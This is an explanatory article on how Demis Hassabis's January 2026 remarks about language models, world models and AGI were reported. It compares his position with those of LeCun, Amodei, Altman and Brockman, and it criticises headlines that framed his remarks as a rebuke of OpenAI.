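# Reactions to Demis Hassabis's January 2026 remarks on language models and world models

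## What Hassabis said in January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the American broadcaster CNBC published a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, lack a model of how the world works, and that researchers will need something more to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. Hassabis, a British artificial intelligence researcher, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, at the time of the interview. Fortune's *Demis Hassabis Takes on New Roles at Google Deepmind Amid C-Suite Shake-up* covered his later change of jobs in August 2026, and the transcript page for *The future of AI in 61 minutes* (2026) lists him as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of Google DeepMind.

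Within a week, the Times of India and the French technology site Developpez.com had presented Hassabis's remarks as a blow to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, presented them as agreement that ChatGPT is a dead end. Both readings go beyond what Hassabis is reported to have said in the interview.

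### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which may be a word or part of one. During training, the network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks instead of just continuing a text.

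Hassabis often uses "foundation models", a broader term than "language models", for systems such as Gemini. A foundation model is any large general-purpose model, and many learn from images, sound and video as well as text. The difference is easy to lose in a headline, but it matters because a criticism of models trained only on text would not automatically apply to a model also trained on a lot of video.

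Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and larger networks. It is unclear how much improvement this can bring. On the Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, Hassabis told the presenter Hannah Fry that his laboratory put about half its effort into scaling and half into new ideas, and that he expected artificial general intelligence to need both.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast introduced it as AI that is smarter than humans at just about everything. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and he applies that requirement unusually strictly.

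A world model is something inside an AI system that represents how its surroundings work and can be used to predict the results of an action. A robot with a decent world model could predict that a glass pushed past the edge of a table will fall, without pushing it first. Researchers disagree about what form a world model has to take, and much of the dispute over Hassabis's remarks stems from this disagreement.

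### The CNBC interview

The interview was the debut episode of The Tech Download, a CNBC podcast about technology and investing. The hosts, Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach, met Hassabis in London, and the episode runs 52 minutes and 40 seconds. It came out on 15 January, although a Danish listing of CNBC's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) gives the date as 16 January. *DeepMind CEO Challenges OpenAI's Strategy, Advocates for "World Models"* (2026), from the AI news site Creati.ai, dates his remarks to 19 January.

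English-language searches found no transcript or usable recording of the episode. This account therefore relies on CNBC's description and the two fullest written accounts, one unsigned and one from a Vietnamese newspaper. These sources establish the outline of Hassabis's argument but are much weaker evidence of his exact words. Creati.ai prints quotations about language models and causation that appear in none of these sources. They may be genuine, but they are too uncertain to rely on.

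*Demis Hassabis* (2026), the unsigned account from Stellar Moments, covers language models but also Google's finances, the reorganisation that put DeepMind at the centre of the company's products, drug discovery, and the state of Chinese AI. Hassabis said Chinese models were just months behind American ones, but he doubted that Chinese laboratories had yet shown they could invent something fundamentally new. He called inventing something "about 100 times harder" than copying it. He seems to have judged language models and the laboratories by much the same standard, which was whether they could invent something new.

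CNBC's summary in The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026) lists reasoning, planning and continual learning as abilities the models lack. Cát Tiên's newspaper account, *Google CEO DeepMind points out major vulnerabilities of modern AI models*, lists the same three in slightly more detail, as long-term planning, continuous learning and deeper reasoning.

The following week, Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in an interview that current systems could plan over short periods but not over the long term. His example of long-term planning was a person who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years.

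Continual learning is the ability of a model to go on learning after its training has ended. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, contrasts it with the usual practice, where a model learns only when its makers do a new training run every few months. A chatbot can look something up on the web and use it in the same conversation, but this does not change the underlying network. Giving the model a user's files does not solve the problem, because the files only sit in its context window, the material it can consult at one time. Hassabis wants experience to alter the model itself. He told Kantrowitz that DeepMind had managed this in games with programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. He left open whether the same methods would work in the messier real world.

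Deeper reasoning is the vaguest item, and the accounts of it don't fully agree. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis said today's language models are good at language and reasoning but fall short in understanding the physical world. CNBC lists reasoning among the missing abilities. The two accounts are compatible if he meant reasoning sustained over long stretches, and he spoke to Kantrowitz of "better long-term reasoning and planning." He probably did not mean that the models cannot reason at all.

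The list rested on an argument about science, which Cát Tiên's account gives roughly as follows. A good scientist with a new idea looks for similar cases in the literature, but also imagines a world in which the idea holds, works out what would happen there, and drops the idea if the result makes no sense. (Einstein imagining chasing a beam of light is the stock example, though the accounts do not attribute it to Hassabis.) This requires an internal picture of the world that remains reliable in situations nobody has yet observed. Hassabis argued that current AI systems cannot build and run such simulations internally to test a hypothesis. They mostly recognise and recombine patterns in their data, and lack a firm grasp of cause and effect or of how one action leads to different results over time. So they struggle to predict, explain or invent anything really new.

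This argument depends mainly on the factual premise that the models have no usable internal simulation of the world, which researchers have tested. If the premise is right, the models need something more, either added to them or learned, but researchers would not necessarily have to abandon them. Hassabis himself rejected the "dead end" view when Kantrowitz interviewed him a week later.

In the Vietnamese report, Hassabis's example of a system with these shortcomings is apparently Gemini 3, Google's own flagship model at the time, so the passage is hard to read as a gibe at a competitor. He was talking about models that handle images and video as well as text. He wanted a world model to begin with intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects and liquids behave (the report's rough English version has "visual physics", almost certainly a slip), but also to cover biology, economics and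 the social sciences. His idea is broader than robots or video generators such as Google's Veo, which are all that some people associate with the term.

According to a summary by Stellar Moments, Hassabis also regarded generating convincing video as a stepping stone and wanted world models efficient enough for practical planning, in which a machine must predict the results of an action before it is time to act.

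CNBC's description of the episode is the most direct evidence of what Hassabis said about how world models relate to language models. It says the episode explains why world models "will likely converge with today's LLMs", which is very different from replacing them, though few of the excited headlines allow for this. The sentence is CNBC's paraphrase, not a quotation, and it is missing from what looks like the earlier listing of the same episode, CNBC's *Demis Hassabis*, which has a different title and a shorter blurb. Still, it fits with what Hassabis told Kantrowitz, that DeepMind had designed Gemini from the start to handle images and video and planned to eventually bring everything together in one model.

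None of these accounts quotes Hassabis naming Altman or OpenAI when he talked about language models. CNBC's two descriptions and Cát Tiên's article mention neither, and in the Stellar Moments summary OpenAI comes up in the hosts' own discussion of which companies would survive if investors lost interest in AI. Nor does any account quote him using the words "dead end". The Times of India's report, as reprinted in Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis may have just dropped ‘bombshell’*, opens with that phrase, but the wording is the newspaper's own, and the only words it quotes from Hassabis are "a world model". Only the recording could confirm whether he named them or used the phrase, though it would be a little odd if reporters who wanted a clash between two chief executives had left out such a quotation.

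### His definition of AGI and his timeline

According to CNBC, Hassabis still expected AGI within a window of five to ten years, which from January 2026 means between 2031 and 2036. He expected its effects to resemble those of the industrial revolution, but "maybe 10 times bigger, 10 times faster". The estimate means little without his definition of AGI, which he gave most fully in his conversation with Kantrowitz in Davos, Switzerland, where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting.

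In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) told Hassabis that Altman had called AGI poorly defined and wished everyone could agree that the field had already passed it and was moving on to superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed flatly. He said that AGI should not become a marketing term and that there had always been a scientific definition. He defines it as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and he stressed that he meant all of them.

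Hassabis set a high standard. The system would have to come up with an important conjecture, not just prove one or solve an equation. In science, he wanted a new theory of physics on the order of Einstein's general relativity, rather than the solution to a hard problem that somebody else had posed. He considered even AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to fall short of that standard. In art, he asked for a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart managed, rather than a pastiche of existing work. The same system would need to be capable of this across all these domains. He also asked for physical intelligence, pointing to the control that elite athletes have over their bodies and to how far robotics still was from it.

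By that measure, he thought the systems of January 2026 were nowhere near, no matter how many Erdős problems they solved (questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which AI systems had been working through). He again estimated five to ten years.

Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, saying the human brain is capable of each of these things because individual humans have done them, however rarely. He would reserve "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

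That reply is consistent, but it does not fully answer the objection. No single person has been Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete, yet Hassabis requires one system to match the best that human brains have achieved in every field. He is free to define AGI that way, but his definition makes "language models are not enough for AGI" a milder claim than it would be from someone with a lower bar. A model could do most of the work that people are paid for and still fall well short of AGI in his sense.

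### His other interviews that month

Hassabis spent the week after the CNBC episode in Davos, where AI dominated many of the discussions (Fortune, 2026). He gave so many interviews there that his remarks are easy to attribute to the wrong one, and two of his January interviews were with CNBC.

- 15 January: CNBC's The Tech Download, with Kharpal and Kovach.
- 19–23 January, the week of the forum: a World Economic Forum panel with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; an interview with Axios; and a live conversation that the newsletter Sources published the week after as *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*.
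- 20 January: Bloomberg, with Emily Chang, the subject of Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).
- 21 January: Semafor, written up by Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.
- 21 January: the audio of the Kantrowitz interview, as Big Technology Podcast's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026). The text followed on 29 January.
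- 24 January: CNBC again, this time with Andrew Ross Sorkin, in Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026).

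## Dead end, not enough alone, or key component

Reactions to Hassabis's interviews conflated three claims about language models. The first is that the models are a dead end, meaning they will not be an essential part of an AGI system, so improving them brings nobody closer to building one. The second is that AGI needs them but also needs something they lack. The third is that they are enough if developers keep scaling them.

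Early aviation shows why "not enough" does not mean "dead end". A petrol engine cannot fly by itself, even with twice the power, because an aeroplane also needs wings and a way to steer. The Wright brothers still put an engine in the aeroplane they flew in 1903. Strapping feathered wings to a person's arms was a dead end, since better feathers did not help and the aeroplane that eventually worked did not use them.

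If language models lack something such as long-term memory or a grasp of physics, they are not enough alone. Calling them a dead end also requires arguing that whatever supplies the missing part will make them unnecessary. Hassabis has not made that argument, though the researcher Yann LeCun has come much closer to it.

Each claim also implies a different use of research money. If scaling is enough, the money should go to chips, data centres and data, and work on new designs is mostly insurance. If the models are a dead end, they may still make good products, but money meant for AGI should go elsewhere. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to act on this view. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is building world models, and according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world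 than ChatGPT* it raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round.

If AGI needs language models plus something else, a laboratory has to fund both, and the argument is about how to split the money. Hassabis put DeepMind's split at roughly half and half. In a December 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard complained that the field as a whole was nowhere near that. Bouchard thought the vast majority of funding went to scaling language models and image and video generators, and very little to the science Hassabis says is missing. The post gave no figures, so this is an impression, though a plausible one. A laboratory that wants to pursue both scaling and new ideas also needs hardware for both. Hassabis told Albergotti that memory chips were scarce and that companies had to balance training new models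 against serving the users of existing ones.

### Where Hassabis stands

In the Big Technology interview at Davos, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether the lack of continual learning was a limit of the whole approach. Hassabis answered that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He said it remained to be seen whether scaling existing ideas would be enough, but that if pushed he would side with the people who expect to need something new.

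Hassabis was sure that large foundation models would be "the key component of the final AGI systems", and he said he did not share LeCun's view that they are "some kind of dead end". The only question for him was whether they are "a key component or the only component".

Hassabis rejects the first claim outright, leans towards the second and leaves the third open. He was defending foundation models, not models trained on text alone, but this difference should not be overstated, because LeCun attacks the same commercial systems that Hassabis defends, including Gemini.

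He had given much the same answer on Bloomberg the day before the podcast came out, according to a second-hand summary by Stellar Moments. Asked about transformers, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use, he called the idea that they are a dead end "clearly wrong" and put the chance that they are enough by themselves at 50/50. If they are not, he could imagine "one or two breakthroughs, maybe a small handful, less than five", including world models and better long-term planning. In the same interview, he gave a separate 50 per cent chance of AGI arriving by 2030.

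Hassabis had sounded keener on scaling in December 2025, in an on-stage interview at a San Francisco summit that Axios covered in *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025). Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed'* quotes him as saying, "The scaling of the current systems, we must push that to the maximum." He said scaling would at the least be a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety of the AGI system".

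Taken alone, that last remark makes him sound as if he believes the third claim. Business Insider adds to the confusion by paraphrasing him as saying both that scaling alone will probably reach AGI and that he suspects one or two other breakthroughs will be necessary. The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* reports only that one or two innovations will probably still be required. The unsigned notes in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* include the same point and specify breakthroughs on the level of the transformer. This fits what he said in January. His position seems to have barely changed in those weeks, although reporters presented him first as a champion of scaling and then as a critic of language models.

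DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one example of what "key component" could mean. Hassabis mentioned it when he told Kantrowitz that he was very interested in hybrid systems. It combines language models with evolutionary methods. The language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. The system depends on the language model for proposals and on the test to tell the good ones from the bad.

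Scaling and breakthroughs are harder to separate than the 50/50 figure suggests. Hassabis said that scaling up "also involves innovation", so one researcher might count a new training method as scaling and another as a breakthrough.

He also gave limited support for his certainty. He told Kantrowitz that DeepMind had kept seeing great improvements and that existing techniques had plenty of headroom left. That is a good reason to keep scaling, but it does not show that the final system will contain a foundation model.

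The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes an earlier public quarrel with LeCun in which Hassabis made a more theoretical argument. He wrote that human brains and foundation models are both approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If Hassabis is right, a foundation model could in principle learn whatever a brain can. But the argument leaves open how much time, memory and data this would take, so LeCun could accept it and still think the approach hopeless in practice.

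### LeCun's argument at Davos

LeCun made his case at AI House Davos in conversation with Marc Pollefeys, a computer vision researcher at ETH Zurich. His first premise was that language models succeed because "language is easy", as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. His reasoning, which he explains more fully in an interview with a Google executive, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), is that there are only so many words, so a model can assign each one a probability even though it can't predict with certainty which comes next. On this view, passing the bar exam is little evidence that a system could clear a dinner table.

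The second premise is that the physical world is hard to model because data from cameras and other sensors are continuous, noisy and full of unpredictable detail. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of the talk, gives LeCun's example of a video in which the camera pans across a room and stops. A model asked to continue the video would have to predict what the people out of shot look like, which the footage doesn't show. Nobody knows how to assign probabilities to all possible next frames, as a language model does with words. Pollefeys objected that predicting pixels can work for narrow tasks where a robot starts from a known position. LeCun replied "absolutely no way in hell" and cited 15 years of failed attempts on natural video.

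This premise applies to foundation models as well as to models trained on text, so the disagreement with Hassabis isn't just about terminology. Hassabis sees convincing video as a stepping stone, and he told Kantrowitz that generating a scene is one way to show an understanding of it. LeCun thinks a model can produce attractive video without capturing the underlying physics.

LeCun also argued that a system cannot plan a sequence of actions unless it can predict their consequences, and that current systems can't do this. At another Davos event, covered in a second Stellar Moments summary, also titled *Yann LeCun* (2026), he pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about ten hours of practice. Companies have trained autonomous cars on millions of hours of data without reaching Level 5, the grade for a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. Hassabis accepts much of this,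 since he also thinks long-term planning in the real world requires a world model. But the lack of household robots and Level 5 cars is evidence only about the systems built so far, and a later system that succeeds may still include a language model.

LeCun often supports the argument with a calculation that Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second, so two eyes deliver around 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. Raw bytes are a crude measure, though, because what a child sees at one moment is nearly identical to what it saw a moment before. At most, the comparison shows that text alone leaves out a great deal. Developers can respond by training on video,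 as Google does, and then the dispute returns to whether their methods can learn much from it.

LeCun's last point was that the industry is "completely LLM-pilled", with everyone in Silicon Valley "digging the same trench". He later explained in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* that the term describes people who believe scaling language models leads to superintelligence, as if they had taken a pill and been hypnotised. He argues that laboratories poach each other's engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none can risk trying something different. He may well be right about the incentives. That would be a reason to fund more alternatives, but not evidence that they work or that the current approach is a dead end. Both he and Hassabis also have companies to promote.

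LeCun has sometimes meant less by "dead end" than the phrase suggests. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him whether he still considered language models a dead end. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun blames the "soundbite habit" and says he meant a dead end for reaching human-level AI, "in the sense that they're not sufficient". He expected the models to keep a role because, in his view, they are extremely good at turning thoughts into language.

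That is close to saying that language models are not enough alone, although LeCun called them a dead end. He still disagreed with Hassabis about how large their role would be. LeCun wanted other methods to form the basis of the system, with a language model putting into words what another part had worked out. Hassabis expects the foundation model to be the key component.

At Davos in 2026, LeCun said that training language models would never lead to human-level intelligence. A few days later, the New York Times ran a report on his warning with "Dead End" in the headline, according to NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). In an April lecture, he said that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

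Part of the dispute is about what counts as a language model. LeCun told Thompson that the models use a fixed amount of computation on each word, however hard the question. That is true of each word, but a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can use more words, and so more computation, on a harder problem. Some systems also generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. LeCun acknowledged this in the conversation with Manyika, but said that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs". If somebody eventually builds AGI from a language model, a memory and a planner, LeCun and Hassabis could both be right that language models were the key component but not enough alone.

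### Amodei and Altman

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman were much more optimistic about existing systems. Kahn reported that Amodei told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Amodei was more careful on his panel with Hassabis, where, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. He thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, "maybe a little longer", and found it hard to see how it could take longer than a few years.

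He said on the panel that models become more capable as developers put more computing power into them, but that was only part of his argument. He also expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation, which would speed up work on the generation after that. This makes the question of missing breakthroughs less decisive, because even if today's models lack something essential, they could help researchers find it. A model can therefore be enough to get to AGI without becoming AGI itself.

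Hassabis agreed that such a loop could work in coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. He was less sure about the natural sciences, where testing a prediction may require an experiment, and about robotics, where hardware slows the process. He also said that closing the loop fully in some domains "may need AGI itself". If he is right, the loop cannot be what produces AGI in those domains. Amodei thought their difference over timing ultimately came down to how fast AI companies could close the loop on coding, which is a more specific question than whether one believes in scaling and one that events can test.

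Adam Brown, a researcher at Hassabis's DeepMind, also defended the more traditional case for scaling in an earlier debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder, he argued that simple next-word prediction, scaled up massively, produces complexity that people perceive as understanding.

Kahn wrote that Altman, who was not at Davos, had said humanity was already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. Kantrowitz put a weaker version to Hassabis, in which Altman only wished that everyone could agree on this. If AGI has already arrived, the systems of 2025 were enough for it, but by a lower bar than Hassabis's. The two men could agree on everything those systems can do and still disagree about whether they are enough for AGI.

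### Fortune's grouping of Hassabis with LeCun

Kahn's 23 January article set Hassabis and LeCun against Amodei and Altman. Near the top, it says that two experts at Davos asserted that large language models "are not a path to human-level intelligence". It then quotes Hassabis calling today's systems "nowhere near" AGI and says LeCun "went further".

The grouping is right about the current state of the technology. Hassabis and LeCun both thought that the models of January 2026 fell well short of human intelligence, and their lists of what was missing overlap heavily: memory, planning, better reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. Their timelines were also similar. Hassabis said five to ten years, and LeCun had told Thompson that getting onto a good path to human-level AI would take at least five years and possibly ten or more. Both disagreed with Amodei on the question in Kahn's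 headline, how close human-level intelligence is.

But "not a path" is a claim about where the models lead, and Hassabis disagrees with LeCun about that. Saying that LeCun "went further" is misleading because it suggests he holds a bolder version of the same view. Hassabis had told the Axios audience to push scaling to the maximum, whereas LeCun left Meta partly because it was spending tens of billions of dollars on scaling. Hassabis is closer to Amodei than to LeCun on what a laboratory should fund.

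Kahn also made Hassabis sound more definite than he was. Kahn wrote that Hassabis told the panel there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the decade, "though not through models built exactly like today's AI systems". In the transcript, the moderator brings up the 50 per cent figure from the year before, and Hassabis says he is on roughly the same timeline. He then says there "may be one or two missing ingredients".

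The most serious problem with Kahn's article is that it omits Hassabis's rejection of LeCun's "dead end" view. Kahn quotes Hassabis on the need for one or two more breakthroughs and attributes the quote to a later, Google-sponsored talk. But the wording almost exactly matches the Big Technology interview, where Hassabis rejects LeCun's view later in the same answer. Big Technology Podcast had released the audio two days before the article came out.

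## How the press made the remarks a rebuke of Sam Altman

On 18 January 2026, three days after CNBC released the episode, the Indian Express covered it as a story about the capabilities that current AI systems lack, which is roughly how CNBC had described it. Altman was not yet an obvious part of the story.

The Times of India turned the same interview into a story about two chief executives. According to its headline, Hassabis "may have just dropped 'bombshell' for OpenAI CEO Sam Altman", and its opening, which Telecomlive reprinted, calls his argument "a direct shot at Sam Altman's scaling strategy". On 20 January Developpez.com, a French site for software developers, wrote of a "bomb" and a possible dead end. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest* also relied on the Times of India.

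The French headline closely follows the Indian one. Its "bomb" is the French equivalent of "bombshell", and both outlets also mention a possible dead end. Two journalists might each have thought of a bomb, but they are less likely to have both added a hedged "dead end" independently, since no account of the interview quotes Hassabis using that phrase. Developpez.com probably took the idea from the Times of India, directly or through another site, although Telecomlive's copy has no date to confirm which came first. If so, both reports reflect one newspaper's interpretation. Developpez.com is also a single specialist site, so its headline doesn't show how French newspapers interpreted the interview.

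The Times of India hedged in its headline ("may have") and first sentence ("might be a dead end"), but a few lines later it wrote without hedging that Hassabis "says that approach hits a fundamental wall". The article also changes the goal under discussion, from superintelligence in the first sentence, which is about ChatGPT's path to it, to scientific breakthroughs in the next, which is about whether language models can make them. Hassabis's own estimate was for AGI, which he distinguishes from superintelligence.

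The doubt about scaling was also too familiar to be a bombshell. LeCun had told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. Hassabis himself had been saying for weeks that AGI would probably need new ideas as well as scale.

### OpenAI's bet on scaling

The Times of India's opening implies that OpenAI has bet on making language models bigger, that Hassabis thinks bigger language models cannot be enough, and that he was therefore criticising Altman. This conclusion would be weak even if both premises were true, because a person can doubt a method without criticising everyone who uses it. The premises also need some correction.

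OpenAI has spent heavily on computing power. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as leading the most ambitious and expensive infrastructure build-out in the technology industry's history, and as turning Altman's vision into hardware. In a February 2025 blog post, Altman had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view.

But not all of that hardware is for training bigger models. Fortune connected the build-out to inference, or running finished models for users. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs data centres to answer their questions whether or not it thinks scaling leads to AGI.

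OpenAI was also doing more than scaling language models when the January reports appeared. It still had Sora, its video generator, and Hassabis regards video generation as a step towards a world model. The newspaper's description fitted OpenAI better a few months later, after the company had shut Sora down. In April 2026 Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that people had debated how far text models could go and whether they could have a real conception of how the world operates. He thought OpenAI had "definitively answered that question" and that text models would go all the way to AGI.

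Brockman's statement directly contradicts the view that the Times of India attributed to Hassabis, and is a much better basis for a story about a clash. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* set Brockman against both LeCun and Hassabis. Brockman was answering questions about world models, and Kantrowitz had brought up Hassabis's remark that Google's image generator, Nano Banana, felt close to AGI.

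Brockman's reasons were partly practical. He said that Sora sat on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, the models behind ChatGPT, and that OpenAI didn't have the computing power to pursue both. It would continue the Sora research only for robotics. Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by focusing on text. Although Brockman was sure that the GPT series would reach AGI, he replied, "Absolutely, yes," and added that a company in this field has to make a bet.

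"Text models" is also a loose name for what Brockman was defending. The GPT series handles speech, and he said that ChatGPT's image generator runs on the GPT architecture too. He contrasted it with diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. By Hassabis's usage, the GPT series is a family of foundation models, much like Gemini. OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ more over how much to invest in video and simulation than over whether a model should process anything besides text.

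The newspaper summarised OpenAI's method as "bigger and faster", which leaves out most of what Brockman described. He said that the company's next base model, code-named Spud, contained about two years of research. After the initial training on data, OpenAI puts such a model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises solving problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. Brockman also said that progress no longer depended only on the model, because the surrounding software, which supplies the model with information and lets it take actions, had become important too.

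Altman does not claim that scaling is enough. In a February 2026 Forbes profile, quoted in TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he first said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one. He said that getting to AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and added, "I don't think we need a big one."

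Hassabis thinks AGI probably needs one or two big breakthroughs. He and Altman do disagree, but by much less than if one believed in scale and the other in world models. There is also no agreed way to measure the size of a breakthrough. If continual learning turned out to need three clever changes to the training process, Altman could call them medium-sized breakthroughs, while Hassabis could call the result a big innovation.

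### Google scales language models too

The second premise, that Hassabis thinks scaled-up language models cannot be enough, presents a leaning as a firm conclusion. He told Kantrowitz that Google could pursue both scaling and new ideas "with maximum force", which would make little sense if he thought scaling had reached a fundamental limit. Albergotti reported that Google was planning an "unprecedented" build-out of data centres to train and run AI models.

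Google is spending enormous sums on language models that share any limitations of the technology, so the CNBC remarks would be an odd way to attack a competitor.

If Hassabis had wanted to rebuke a company for relying on language alone, Anthropic would have been a more obvious choice than OpenAI. In the longer text of the Davos interview, which Kantrowitz published in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis said that Anthropic concentrates on coding and language and makes no image, multimodal or world models. But he praised the company, congratulating it on Claude Code, its programming tool, and saying it was "very, very good" at the work it had chosen.

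The Times of India nevertheless used the same frame a month later, when it covered Hassabis's February appearance at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The full headline of its article, *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabis shares three reasons*, referred to three reasons why Altman's "ultimate goal" for OpenAI "cannot be realised". That goal was AGI. Two of the reasons were the gaps in continual learning and long-term planning that Hassabis had already listed in January. The third was that current systems are uneven. They can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and still get elementary maths wrong if someone phrases the question a certain way.

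The article's text does not support the "cannot" in its headline. The opening paragraph limits the claim to the near future, and a later passage notes that Hassabis expects AGI within five to ten years. None of his quoted remarks mention Altman or OpenAI. The newspaper made the link to Altman itself, observing that AGI is also OpenAI's long-term objective. Google DeepMind has the same objective and faces the same three gaps, so the headline would have been just as accurate about Hassabis.

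World models are not among the three reasons either. The January and February reports share Altman's name in the headline, which seems to have been put there to attract readers.

### What Hassabis has said about Altman

The newspaper exaggerated a real quarrel. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". The next month Hassabis called such talk "nonsense", which Futurism took as a clear shot at OpenAI. In the fuller quotation in Windows Central, he referred to "some of our competitors" without naming any, but Futurism was probably right, because Altman's claim was recent and very similar to the ones Hassabis was criticizing.

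Hassabis objected that the models had some PhD-level abilities but were not capable across the board. This objection is about how companies describe their products, and it doesn't settle whether a larger language model would be less uneven.

Hassabis was blunter at Davos. Responding to Altman's wish to treat AGI as a milestone already passed, he began, "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not." He also complained about the use of AGI as a marketing term "for commercial gain". Heise's German report on the interview, *Google DeepMind CEO*, said he "didn't spare" OpenAI or Altman.

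Kantrowitz later turned to advertising. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would soon start testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, and Kantrowitz repeated a social media joke that companies whose business model is advertising must be nowhere close to AGI. Hassabis took the joke seriously and said such decisions were "tells". He referred back to claims by "Sam and others" that AGI was around the corner and asked, "Why would you bother with ads then?"

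The idea seems to be that a company about to own a machine that can do any intellectual work would have better ways to make money. The question is fair, but a company that expects AGI in two or three years still has to pay for computing power until then, and its costs rise as its models grow. OpenAI was projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The advertisements show that it needed revenue, but they are weak evidence of what Altman believed, and even weaker evidence of whether language models can get to AGI.

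Hassabis put the point more gently in other interviews that week. On 20 January he told the journalist Alex Heath, in Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, that it was interesting OpenAI had gone for advertising so early. "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue," he said. The next day, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), he said he was "a little bit surprised" but saw nothing wrong with advertisements as such. He worried that people, who expect an assistant to work for them, might stop trusting its recommendations if advertisers were paying for it.

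The Kantrowitz interview was a rebuke of Altman, but the audio came out on 21 January, a day after the Developpez.com report, so it cannot have been the basis for that headline. The subjects also differed. At Davos, Hassabis criticised Altman over the meaning of AGI, its marketing and the business model. His harshest words about Altman and his clearest rejection of the "dead end" view come from the same conversation.

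The two companies do differ on when AGI might arrive. Axios contrasted Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years with the view of people at OpenAI and Anthropic that it could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. A newspaper that wanted a disagreement between Hassabis and Altman could have reported this one without adding anything to it.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's executives at Davos replied about advertising, not world models. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told a panel on 21 January that the company needed a strong business model to bring AI to more people. She said its mission was AGI for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can ...", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

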